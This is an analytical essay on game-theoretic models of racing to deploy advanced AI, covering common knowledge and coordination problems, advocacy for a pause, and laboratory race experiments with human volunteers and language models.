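Detection must also leave enough time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two states whose computing power keeps growing, so a secret advance takes less and less time. In the main example, voluntary cooperation is sustainable only until month 18.9.

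### When the shared loss drops out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players who are ready to deploy AGI. Each compares deploying first with letting the other go first. Suppose the prize is worth 30 and goes entirely to whoever deploys first, deployment costs 10, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, each player loses 100. Going first is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −6. Letting the rival go first is worth −20, because the rival's AI is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. Each player therefore prefers to deploy first, despite expecting a loss.

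If each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the two figures become −186 and −200, so going first is still better by 14. In this example, a player goes first whenever the prize exceeds 12.5, however bad a catastrophe would be. But deployment is worth more than nothing only if the prize exceeds a higher threshold, which is 37.5 for a loss of 100 and 262.5 for a loss of 1,000. The paper calls the range between 12.5 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", which widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

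The paper applies this reasoning to warning shots, limited disasters that might alert people to a greater danger. Even if a warning shot convinced both players that a full catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 rather than 100, they would still race. It would slow them only if it led to a change in the payoffs.

One such change, making a developer liable for 200 if its AI turned out to be unsafe, would raise the threshold for going first from 12.5 to 62.5. At that level, deployment benefits the two players combined. The developer would have to deposit the money beforehand, since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that no company or state could afford a deposit of twice its loss from global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help. Guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would also raise the threshold to 62.5.

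A warning shot could even speed up the race if each developer thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose a developer believes that its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −100, letting the rival go first has an expected payoff of −30, and the developer would rather go first however small the prize. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −1,000, the developer's perceived safety advantage is worth ten times as much, which increases the pressure to go first. The paper argues that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified their companies' part in the race by claiming to be safer than others.

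However, the argument about warning shots covers only changes in how bad developers think a catastrophe would be, and a disaster could also change how likely they think one is. If the players came to believe that their AI had a 40% chance of being safe instead of 80%, the prize above which they would prefer to go first would rise from 12.5 to 25, because the winner would be less likely to enjoy it. With a prize of 20, both would then prefer not to go first. A warning shot could therefore slow this race without any new law, but only if the prize was modest.

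### Whether waiting can prevent the catastrophe

The shared loss does not affect a player's choice because a player that waits is certain to become the follower, and the model has no outcome in which neither deploys. If the model included that outcome and gave it a value of 0, a player facing a prize of 30 would wait rather than accept the −6 from going first, provided it expected its rival to wait too. The size of the catastrophe would then affect its choice.

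The paper makes much the same calculation for a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The worse a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. The paper's contrast between AI and nuclear weapons therefore depends on the claim that holding back preserves peace in a nuclear standoff but not in an AI race.

The paper defends this claim on the grounds that the race is already under way and that the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". It contrasts its result with that of a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts and cooperation is stable if the danger is large enough. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but argues that no opponent is certain to, and that each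 side can influence the other's choice.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has more in common with the preemption model than their conclusions suggest. If two developers are level and one will race whatever happens, the other can't lower the frontier by slowing down, so it gives up profit without reducing the danger. With any lag before rivals see new capabilities, joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every level of hazard. Without a lag, a high hazard rules out the racing strategy because a developer that is ahead can lower the frontier by itself. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for a developer that is ahead or whose rival will respond.

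The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how rivals react when a developer holds back. The size of the catastrophe doesn't explain this, since developers lose only their future profits in the model where they show restraint, whereas the loss can be arbitrarily large in the preemption model. Evidence about how rivals react would do more to settle the disagreement than a better estimate of the danger.

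### States that might pause alone

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, and each either races or pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if it paused. A state that pauses alone is less likely to win but still can, so its pause reduces the danger somewhat.

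Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of a safe win rises to 69.5%, but the chance of catastrophe is 12.3%. The 19.5-point gain makes racing worthwhile unless a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

Pausing is much less attractive when the rival races. The state that pauses wins only 18% of the time, so pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, while the state's chance of a safe win falls from 42.5% to 18%. A state will pause alone only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

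These thresholds determine which of four "strategic worlds" the states are in:

- **Preemption:** Below 1.6, both states race.
- **Trust:** Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, and either both pause or both race.
- **Safe Harmony:** Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect of each other.
- **Subversion:** The state that is ahead pauses while the other races to overtake it. This can't happen when the states are equally capable.

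Subversion becomes possible when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The frontrunner will pause, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard won't pause until that ratio reaches 3.6. If the frontrunner's government persuaded the laggard to raise its estimate of the ratio from 2 to 3, the laggard would not change its choice, but raising the estimate to 4 would end the race.

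The thresholds also depend on how sure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. Doubling their uncertainty lowers the thresholds for equally capable states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners becomes a less reliable way to win.

A government that equates catastrophe with human extinction might well consider it more than 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, but one that fears foreign domination nearly as much as extinction would not. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. These show rising concern, but not how governments weigh catastrophe against losing the race.

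Each state in the model also chooses only once, so neither can respond to what the other does. The model treats the harm from a catastrophe as an objective fact, and leaves cases where states disagree about that harm or don't know each other's views for later work.

### Waiting in order to learn

A developer may also hold back because it expects to know more later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. A state that waits may learn more, and it can use the technology without risk once it has fully mastered it, but its rival may win first. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, called its enmity.

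In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state starts ahead, and each has a 25% chance per period of improving its knowledge. Their choices depend on the risk of disaster each time one of them deploys its most powerful version. If that risk is below about 17%, both deploy that version immediately. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader uses a safer version. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and if the laggard catches up, both use a safer version.

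In this model, states show more restraint when they believe the danger is greater, so a safety improvement can raise the overall chance of a disaster. For example, if engineers reduced the risk from just above 20% to just below 17%, both states would start deploying their most powerful versions. Evidence that lowered the states' estimates of the risk by the same amount would affect their choices similarly. Further safety improvements would eventually bring the overall risk down again.

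These results describe the safest equilibrium available, which states might not reach. Stafford and colleagues find that when the incentives to cut corners are moderate, states hold back only if they expect their rival to do so. A hostile laggard that is close enough to win by cutting corners can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. A laggard that is less hostile or further behind tends to wait, and the race becomes more dangerous when that laggard catches up.

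### Which beliefs about the danger matter

A warning can change what developers think about the probability of a catastrophe, its severity, or the likely response of their rivals. The models differ on which of these beliefs affects the race:

| Model | Higher probability | Greater severity | Rival's expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Favours pacing | Not considered beyond the loss of all profits | Decisive at intermediate hazard |
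| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Raises the prize needed to go first | No effect, or more haste if a developer thinks it is safer than its rival | Assumed to deploy if the other waits |
| Roussel and colleagues | Fixed at 15% for a state that races and wins | Favours pausing | Decisive in the Trust world |
| Stafford and colleagues | Favours waiting or using a safer version | Matters relative to the cost of losing | Decisive in a middle range |

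Evidence that a catastrophe is more likely has the most consistent effect, since it favours restraint in all three models that let the probability vary. Evidence that a catastrophe would be worse has a less consistent effect, because a company that already expects to lose everything in one has no further commercial reason for caution if it learns that many other people would die too.

Neither kind of evidence is enough to make a developer slow down if it is level with its rival and sure that the rival will carry on regardless. The developer would also need to believe that its rival would notice the slowdown and slow down too.

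## Whether coordination requires common knowledge

In the middle region of the release game, each developer holds back only if it expects its rival to hold back. Work on such problems shows that players can often rely on each other with much less than common knowledge of their situation. An earlier line of thought, which goes back to David Hume, held that common knowledge was necessary. If that were right, private talks among the heads of AI companies could never be enough.

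### From expectations to common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument from Hume, who held that people can act together only if each knows what to expect of the others. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go wherever the other will go. The husband has to predict where his wife will go, but that depends on where she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on with no natural end.

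The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of social conventions on this chain in 1969. Nobody can reason through infinitely many steps, so Lewis looked for a finite basis that implies all of them, and he found it in public events. If everyone notices an event, can tell from it that everyone else has noticed it, and knows that the others will draw the same conclusion from it, then that conclusion is common knowledge.

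In 1976, Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically and proved that two people who start from the same prior beliefs can't have common knowledge that they disagree about a probability. If it is common knowledge that one developer puts q at 2% and another at 4%, they must have started from different prior beliefs, and comparing test results might not resolve their disagreement.

A model by Chwe, described in the encyclopedia entry, shows why it matters who talks to whom. Four people are each willing to join a protest if at least three of the four take part, but each knows only whether the people she talks to are willing. If they are linked in a square, so that each talks to two others, each knows of three willing people, including herself. Yet nobody protests, because the person opposite her might be unwilling, and her neighbours would then know of only two willing people and not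 risk it. If the four links are rearranged so that three of the people all talk to one another, those three protest. By the same logic, three AI companies that all meet together could achieve more than four that meet only in pairs around a ring.

### The coordinated attack and the electronic mail game

Computer scientists call the problem of unreliable messages the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on opposite hills. They win if both attack while the enemy is unprepared, but a general who attacks alone loses badly. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared, and messengers sometimes get lost. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain why no number of messages makes an attack completely safe. The second general won't attack without hearing from the first, and the first won't attack without a confirmation. The second then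 wants to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

If the generals simply follow orders and don't require complete safety, they can attack after one message and will seldom attack alone. Generals who decide for themselves find it harder to coordinate. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows this with two players whose computers automatically confirm each other's messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through the argument with payoffs of 2 and −4. The same argument applies to the release game.

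Suppose the danger from each early release, q, is equally likely to be 2% or 3.5%. At 2%, releasing early is always better. At 3.5%, each developer gets 6 if both hold and −2 if both release, and holding is better only if the rival is at least 75% likely to hold. Developer A has run a test and knows the true figure, but developer B does not. If the figure is 3.5%, A's computer sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a one in ten chance of being lost. Each developer then decides whether to hold or release early, and sees only the messages its own computer has sent and received.

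- **B has received nothing.** There is a 91% chance that A had nothing to send because the danger is 2%, in which case A releases. B therefore releases.
- **A has sent one message and received no confirmation.** Either the message went missing (10%) or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (90% × 10%, or 9%). The chance that B received nothing is therefore 10 in 19, or 53%, and B then releases. A thinks B is at most 47% likely to hold, far below the 75% it needs, so A releases too.
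- **B has received one message, and its confirmation has had no answer.** The same calculation gives a 53% chance that A never got the confirmation. A would then release, so B does as well.

The same argument applies to every later message. When the danger is 3.5%, at least ten messages arrive in 35% of exchanges. In those exchanges, both developers know the danger, know that the other knows it, and so on through about ten levels. Both still release, and each gets −2 when it could have had 6.

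More reliable messages don't help. If only one in a thousand is lost, far more messages arrive before the exchange stops. But the developer left waiting still can't tell whether its last message or the reply to it was lost, and the two are almost equally likely.

### Common p-belief

Morris and Shin show that a single message can work where an endless exchange of confirmations fails. Suppose A sends one message when the danger is 3.5%, and B's computer sends no reply. A is then 90% sure that B has the message, which is above the 75% it needs to justify holding. If B plans to hold whenever it gets the message, A should hold, and if A plans to hold whenever the danger is 3.5%, B should hold once the message arrives. Both then hold in 90% of the cases in which the danger is 3.5%. They may not settle on these plans, however, because releasing in every case is also an equilibrium.

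The two arrangements produce different degrees of common p-belief, an idea that Morris and Shin take from *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989). A fact is common p-belief if all the players give it a probability of at least p, are at least that confident that the others do too, and so on at every further level. After the single message arrives, the danger is common 90%-belief. In the exchange of confirmations, the developers are certain at many levels, but their confidence falls below half at the next one. Moderate confidence at every level helps them coordinate more than certainty at only the first ten levels does.

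The mail game also stops unravelling if the higher figure for the danger is 4.5% instead of 3.5%. A developer then needs only 25% confidence, so A's 47% confidence that B got the first message is already enough.

Morris and Shin also report that when the threshold p is below half and everyone's beliefs come from the same prior, a fact with probability 1 − δ is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). Suppose there is a 90% chance that both developers put the danger at 4.5%. With p at 25%, the chance that this fact is common 25%-belief is at least 85%, however badly the developers communicate. Whenever it is, both can hold in equilibrium. So when developers agree that the danger is fairly high, poor communication does little to justify racing.

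Other changes to the mail game also make coordination possible. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players, so neither has to wonder whether the other got its message. If an outside evaluator sent the same test result to both developers, and each copy had a 90% chance of arriving, a developer that received one would be 90% sure that its rival had too, which is enough for coordination at q = 3.5%. Adding more players doesn't make coordination possible by itself. *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination can still fail when players meet in public groups but never all together.

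### Rational players and ordinary conventions

It seems absurd that a general who has exchanged seventeen messages still won't attack. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, traces this result to the models' assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Each step of the argument against attacking requires one player to predict that the other will follow the previous step. If A thinks that B, like most sensible people, will attack after three messages, then A should attack too, even if A could follow the whole argument. Lederman shows that rational players can coordinate after finitely many messages without this assumption, and he cites laboratory studies in which many people do.

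This reply is persuasive for generals and dinner dates but a little less so for AI developers, whose advisers may well think several steps ahead and expect a rival's advisers to do the same. Still, an executive is unlikely to base a release date on how many times two companies have confirmed receiving each other's messages.

Many conventions also work without anyone having thought about what others know. Sillari (2008), in *Common Knowledge and Convention*, notes that evolutionary analyses, in which behaviour spreads because it succeeds, do not require common knowledge in certain classes of games. A driver can keep to the left out of habit, without considering what other drivers know. But such habits take many repetitions to form, and a handful of frontier developers making a few large release decisions a year have had little chance to form one. To limit racing, the habit would also have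 to start from restraint, and a habit of releasing as soon as rivals do is just as stable.

### When each developer has its own estimate

In the mail game, one developer knows the danger exactly. More realistically, each developer has its own slightly inaccurate estimate, as in what is called a global game. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that small errors in these estimates can remove one of the two stable outcomes.

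*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) gives an example with two investors. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, and staying out pays 0. If both know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, either both invest or both stay out. If each has only a private estimate, the only equilibrium is to invest when the estimate is above ½.

The release game has the same structure. Holding beats releasing early by 100q − 3 if the rival holds and by 100q − 5 if it doesn't. Dividing both by 2 gives θ and θ − 1, where θ = (100q − 3)/2, so the cut-off of ½ corresponds to a danger of q = 4%.

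A developer whose estimate is below 3% releases whatever its rival does. One whose estimate is just above 3% thinks its rival's estimate is about as likely to be below its own as above it, so it sees close to an even chance that its rival is below 3% and will release. It would hold only if it were nearly certain that its rival would hold, so it releases too. That makes releasing the better choice for a developer with a slightly higher estimate, and so on up to 4%. Similarly, a developer above 5% always holds, which makes holding the better choice just below 5%, and so on down to 4%. A developer whose estimate is exactly 4% thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold, which is the minimum confidence it needs to hold.

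Suppose the true danger is 3.8% and each developer's estimate is typically off by 0.1 percentage points. Both are practically certain that they would do better if both held back, but each releases with a probability of about 98%. At a true danger of 4.2%, each holds back with a probability of about 98%. Better evidence that raised both estimates from 3.8% to 4.2% would end this race without the developers exchanging any promises.

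Public information changes this result. Morris and Shin observe that financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers announce what everyone already knows. They argue that the reaction can be rational, because traders also learn from a public announcement what the others have heard. For the same reason, a published report on AI danger could have more effect than an identical report that each developer received privately. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* sets out a similar objection, that people who need to coordinate usually generate public information through their interactions, such as market prices, and can use it to coordinate. If this information is accurate enough, more than one outcome is possible again. Two developers could then both hold back at a danger of 3.8%, or both race at 4.2%, outcomes that private estimates alone would rule out.

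Small differences in perception may also make full common knowledge impossible. In Lederman's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice and Bob look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. For all Alice knows, it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it does, then for all Bob knows, it looks 298 cm tall to Alice. If this chain continues, they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than even 100 cm. Immerman replies that people can often rule out some of the values in between, which breaks the chain. Two developers reading the same safety evaluation could generate a similar chain, from 4.5% down to below 3%. But common p-belief is enough for restraint in the release game, so the proposal to slow down together doesn't depend on whether full common knowledge is possible.

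### What two developers must believe at q = 4%

At q = 4%, a developer's expected result depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold:

| Chance that the rival holds | Expected result of holding | Expected result of releasing early |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 | −3 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 6 | 5 |

Suppose both developers put the danger at 4%, but each thinks the other puts it at 2% and is therefore certain to release early. Each then releases early too, since that yields −3 and waiting would yield −4. Each may go on believing that the other puts the danger at 2%, because a developer who did would also have released early.

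Telling A the truth about B's estimate might not be enough to make A hold. A could learn that B also puts the danger at 4% but suspect that B takes A for a sceptic. If that suspicion is right, B will release, so A should too. Even if A is 90% sure that B is worried about the danger, A might be only 40% sure that B will hold, and the table shows that releasing is then slightly better. Common knowledge of the danger is most useful against this kind of doubt, which A and B would remove by openly telling each other their estimates.

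Outside the middle region, such a conversation doesn't change what either developer does. At q = 2%, even a developer that is certain its rival will hold gets 7 by releasing and 6 by holding. At q = 6%, both developers hold without knowing what the other believes.

The existence of a middle region depends on the size of the prize. If releasing alone were worth 11 before counting the danger, instead of 9, releasing would be better when q was below 5% and holding would be better when it was above, whatever the rival did. Beliefs about the rival would then make no difference at any value of q. Anyone who hopes that common knowledge will slow the race is therefore assuming something about the prize as well as the danger.

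### Danger, willingness and compliance

Developers could have common knowledge of three different things: the danger, each developer's willingness to hold back, and the fact that each is actually holding back. They can still race at q = 4% when the danger is common knowledge, so they also need some evidence that the others are willing to hold back.

At q = 4%, a public promise to hold doesn't show that a developer is willing to hold, because sincere and insincere developers would both make it. A developer that intends to release early gets 5 if its rival holds and −3 otherwise, so it gains 8 by persuading its rival to hold. The promise still has some value, because a developer that expects its rival to believe it gets 6 by keeping its word and only 5 by breaking it. At q = 2%, it would do better to break its word.

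Verification can partly substitute for shared beliefs. Suppose B holds first and, before choosing, A can verify this and be sure B won't reverse it. If A also puts the danger at 4%, it will hold, because holding gets it 6 and releasing gets it 5. If A puts the danger at 2%, it will release and leave B with −4. If B releases first, A will release whatever its estimate, and B gets −3. Holding first is therefore worthwhile for B if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that A shares its estimate. When the two chose without seeing each other's choice, B needed to be 50% sure that A would hold.

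Verification can't make up for a low estimate of the danger. At q = 2%, a developer that sees its rival holding back will release and take the market, so verification needs to be combined with a penalty. If detection is certain, a penalty of 6 deters even a developer that sees no danger. If early releases had only a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be twice as large. Developers then don't need common knowledge of the danger, but each must believe that the authorities will enforce the rule.

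Developers could also commit to release policies in advance. Morris and Shin find that the generals can attack together with high probability, even with the endless confirmations, if they can commit to a plan before sending any messages. Coordination fails in the mail game because each player can reconsider after seeing where the messages stopped. A company could similarly commit to delaying a release if an evaluation crosses a stated threshold. This helps only if the company can't quietly drop the commitment when that happens.

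A simple rule is also easier to coordinate on than a finely graded one. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, trying to meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and an indoor restaurant at the other. Both prefer the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet, but above all they want to choose the same spot. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is nearly always right. In dry weather, the first general moves slightly towards the restaurant in case his friend has the wrong forecast. His friend allows for this and moves a little too, and the adjustments continue until both go to the same spot in all weathers. This happens however good the forecast is, as long as it isn't perfect.

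Developers choosing how many weeks to test a model might face something similar if they mainly want to match their rivals. An understanding that testing should lengthen smoothly with the danger could then be replaced by a fixed testing period, however dangerous the model is. With only a few permitted choices, such as release or wait, common p-belief can be enough for coordination.

### Common knowledge in arguments about AI

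The campaign group ControlAI, which briefs legislators and works with journalists, makes the strongest claim, stating on its website that common knowledge of the threat from superintelligent AI "is essential to prevent it". Its plans depend mostly on the simpler goal of making people aware of the threat. ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* identifies lack of basic awareness as the main obstacle to an international ban, because most of the legislators and journalists the group meets have never had the problem explained to them plainly. A reply under the group's impact report (ControlAI, 2026) comes closer to what philosophers mean by common knowledge, describing the aim as getting people to "know that other people know about this risk".

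In the report's plan, informed governments backed by their voters would ban superintelligence at home, form a coalition, and enforce an international agreement through inspections and sanctions. Awareness of the risk is meant to lead to binding rules, which developers would have to obey whatever they believed. That makes the plan less vulnerable to the prisoner's dilemma than a plan for voluntary restraint, although governments would need some confidence in one another to form the coalition. A critic in the discussion of the group's budget plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, raises "mistake vs conflict theory", the question of whether people disagree because some of them are wrong or because their interests clash. Better information corrects mistakes, but it does much less to change the behavior of a company that understands the danger and still expects to gain by racing.

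Other advocates hope that common knowledge could do more to bring about coordination without rules. They compare it to a red traffic light, where drivers stop partly to avoid a fine but also because they trust others to follow the same signals. On this view, the heads of the leading laboratories would have to understand that continuing the race will probably end in disaster, and know that the others understand it too. They would also have to believe that stopping is possible, since a developer that thinks dangerous AI is inevitable has little reason to wait. In the assurance game, too, a belief that everyone will race is enough to cause a race at q = 4%.

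The traffic light comparison favors the view, though, because a driver who runs a red light risks a crash that would mostly harm himself, and he gains a minute at best. He would usually stop even if he expected other drivers to be careless, which puts him closer to the region above 5%. Advocates of the view concede that regulation would still have to deal with people who don't know about the danger or choose to ignore it, and that widespread knowledge of climate change has not stopped many companies and governments from carrying on as before.

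Schulman's more modest comment on *Pacing the Frontier* concerns only the possible need for coordination mechanisms, which he would like laboratories to start designing voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. The statement he signed is close to a public event in Lewis's sense, because it lists 1,171 employees by name and each of them can see who else signed. They include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement makes public that they see a real risk of AI advancing beyond human control and want tools for slowing it deliberately. But it contains no promise to hold back, and it describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. A rival that reads this learns that others want joint restraint, but also that none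 of them plans to slow down first.

### Grace's easy coordination problem

If the developers lack common knowledge, it should be fairly easy to produce, because so few people are involved. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, uses this point to dispute the common view that coordination on AI is incredibly hard. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are among those who seem trapped in the race while warning of its dangers. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Grace asks what would stop them from agreeing to a pause, winning over the other people they need and working out how to police it. China's leader would also have to take part, and she asks whether the obstacle is that nobody can contact him, that he can't be reasoned with, or that the others have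 nothing he wants.

Her question is a useful test of the theory. A few people who can meet in one room don't face the generals' problem of unreliable messengers. If they still don't agree on a pause, the obstacles are more likely to be what they want, what they can promise and whether they could check on each other.

Critics of her argument have pointed to each of these. Some say that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may depend on investors, boards or parent companies that support them because their AI keeps improving, so an executive who agreed to a pause might lose the authority to carry it out. This is a serious objection to an informal deal, but it is weaker against a binding rule, which would also apply to the executive's successor. It is also partly an argument for sharing the knowledge with more people, since a board that understood the danger might not punish an executive for pausing.

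Others doubt that the leaders want mutual restraint at all. A leader might prefer a 49% chance of controlling everything, with a 2% chance of destroying the world, to a guaranteed half share. In the release game, that would mean a much larger prize for releasing alone, and a prize of 11 is already enough to remove the middle region. Or a leader may believe that its own company can build superintelligence safely and that a rival almost certainly can't. Understanding the danger better could then make winning seem more urgent. Some critics also suspect that the warnings are confused, or a cynical way of telling investors that the product is powerful. A meeting would do little to change what leaders want, but it could test whether those who say they would stop if the others did mean it. They could put the offer in writing, with terms for inspection, and see who refused to sign.

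## Laboratory experiments on racing and shared danger

The models described so far assume that players identify and make the choice that benefits them most. Experiments with paid volunteers test whether people behave that way, and whether they become more careful when they know the danger or know that others know it. Researchers have mostly studied racing and shared danger separately. In some experiments players race but risk only their own winnings, while in others the whole group faces a catastrophe but there is no race.

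### A race in which each player bears its own risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up online volunteers and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round, Unsafe also earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

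At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a stated maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback.

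This differs from the catastrophe in the release game because unsafe moves endangered only the player who made them. There was no hazard externality, and a reckless rival was a threat only because it might win. But the design did give the players shared knowledge of the danger. Both read the same instructions, which told them that the other player saw the same information, and each could see the rival's last move and the state of the race.

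The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If each player makes only one kind of move, its expected earnings in units are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the players are in an assurance game. At 60%, Safe has the higher expected payoff only if a player is at least 68% sure that the rival will play Safe, but at 90% the player needs to be only 3% sure. People who responded to these incentives would have played Safe far more often at 90%.

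Players chose Unsafe in 56% of moves at both risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered this comparison before collecting the data, so they could not have picked it from many after seeing the results. They had also planned to test whether people who like risk choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a large but risky one. Players who chose riskier gambles did not choose Unsafe more often.

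Players can switch between moves, so their real incentives are more complicated than the table shows. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum chance is 90%. Some Unsafe play at 90% was therefore sensible, but it is harder to explain why players chose Unsafe just as often as they did at 60%.

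The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, in 64% of moves. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the earlier results. In simple tests, it differs significantly from the other two groups, but the difference is not significant in regressions that control for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk, run on the 338 players with complete data. The groups also played at different times and differed in makeup, with South Africans forming 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people respond to a large change in risk, and none that they respond to the change from 60% to 90%.

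### Copying the rival and falling behind

When the planned tests found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 moves made after the first round. The clearest concerned the rival's last move. In their fullest model, a player who had just played Safe and was roughly level with the rival had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance into 65%. Players who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe later.

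The paper's title refers to another finding, that players who fell behind took more risks, but the evidence for it is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, a player one step further behind was more likely to play Unsafe, by the equivalent of a rise from 50% to about 57%. This effect is barely significant in one version of the fullest model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the version that leaves out first-round moves (p = 0.113). It also reverses for players whose own last move was Unsafe, who were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again when ahead.

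The evidence for an effect of the rival's move is stronger but not conclusive. The statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, and in it the effect is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance. They also warn that these are associations. Each move depends on everything both players have done before, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of any one earlier move.

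If people do copy their rivals, one reckless release could lead to others, even among developers who all started out cautious. Restraint could spread in the same way, since players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. This kind of response sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the preemption model leaves it out.

### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the same race, each playing against a copy of itself. For five of them, the paper gives the share of Unsafe moves at each risk level. The table below compares these with the human players, and with a model by Fernández Domingos and Han in which players gradually imitate more successful strategies:

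| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers, after round 1 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Imitation model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The imitation model predicts that if people learned which strategies earn most, they would shift sharply away from Unsafe as the risk rose. It fits the human results only with much more randomness added. The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, which the human players did much less clearly. Of the other two language models, Claude Opus 5 came closer to the predicted shift, playing Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk.

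These results are a poor guide to how executives would behave, and it isn't certain that the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave their full comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. It never played Unsafe when the instructions described the game as a technology race, but did so up to about 33% of the time under other stories with identical rules. Some of the larger models were just as easy to steer, and their Unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points when the instructions changed an imaginary executive from very cautious to very fond of risk.

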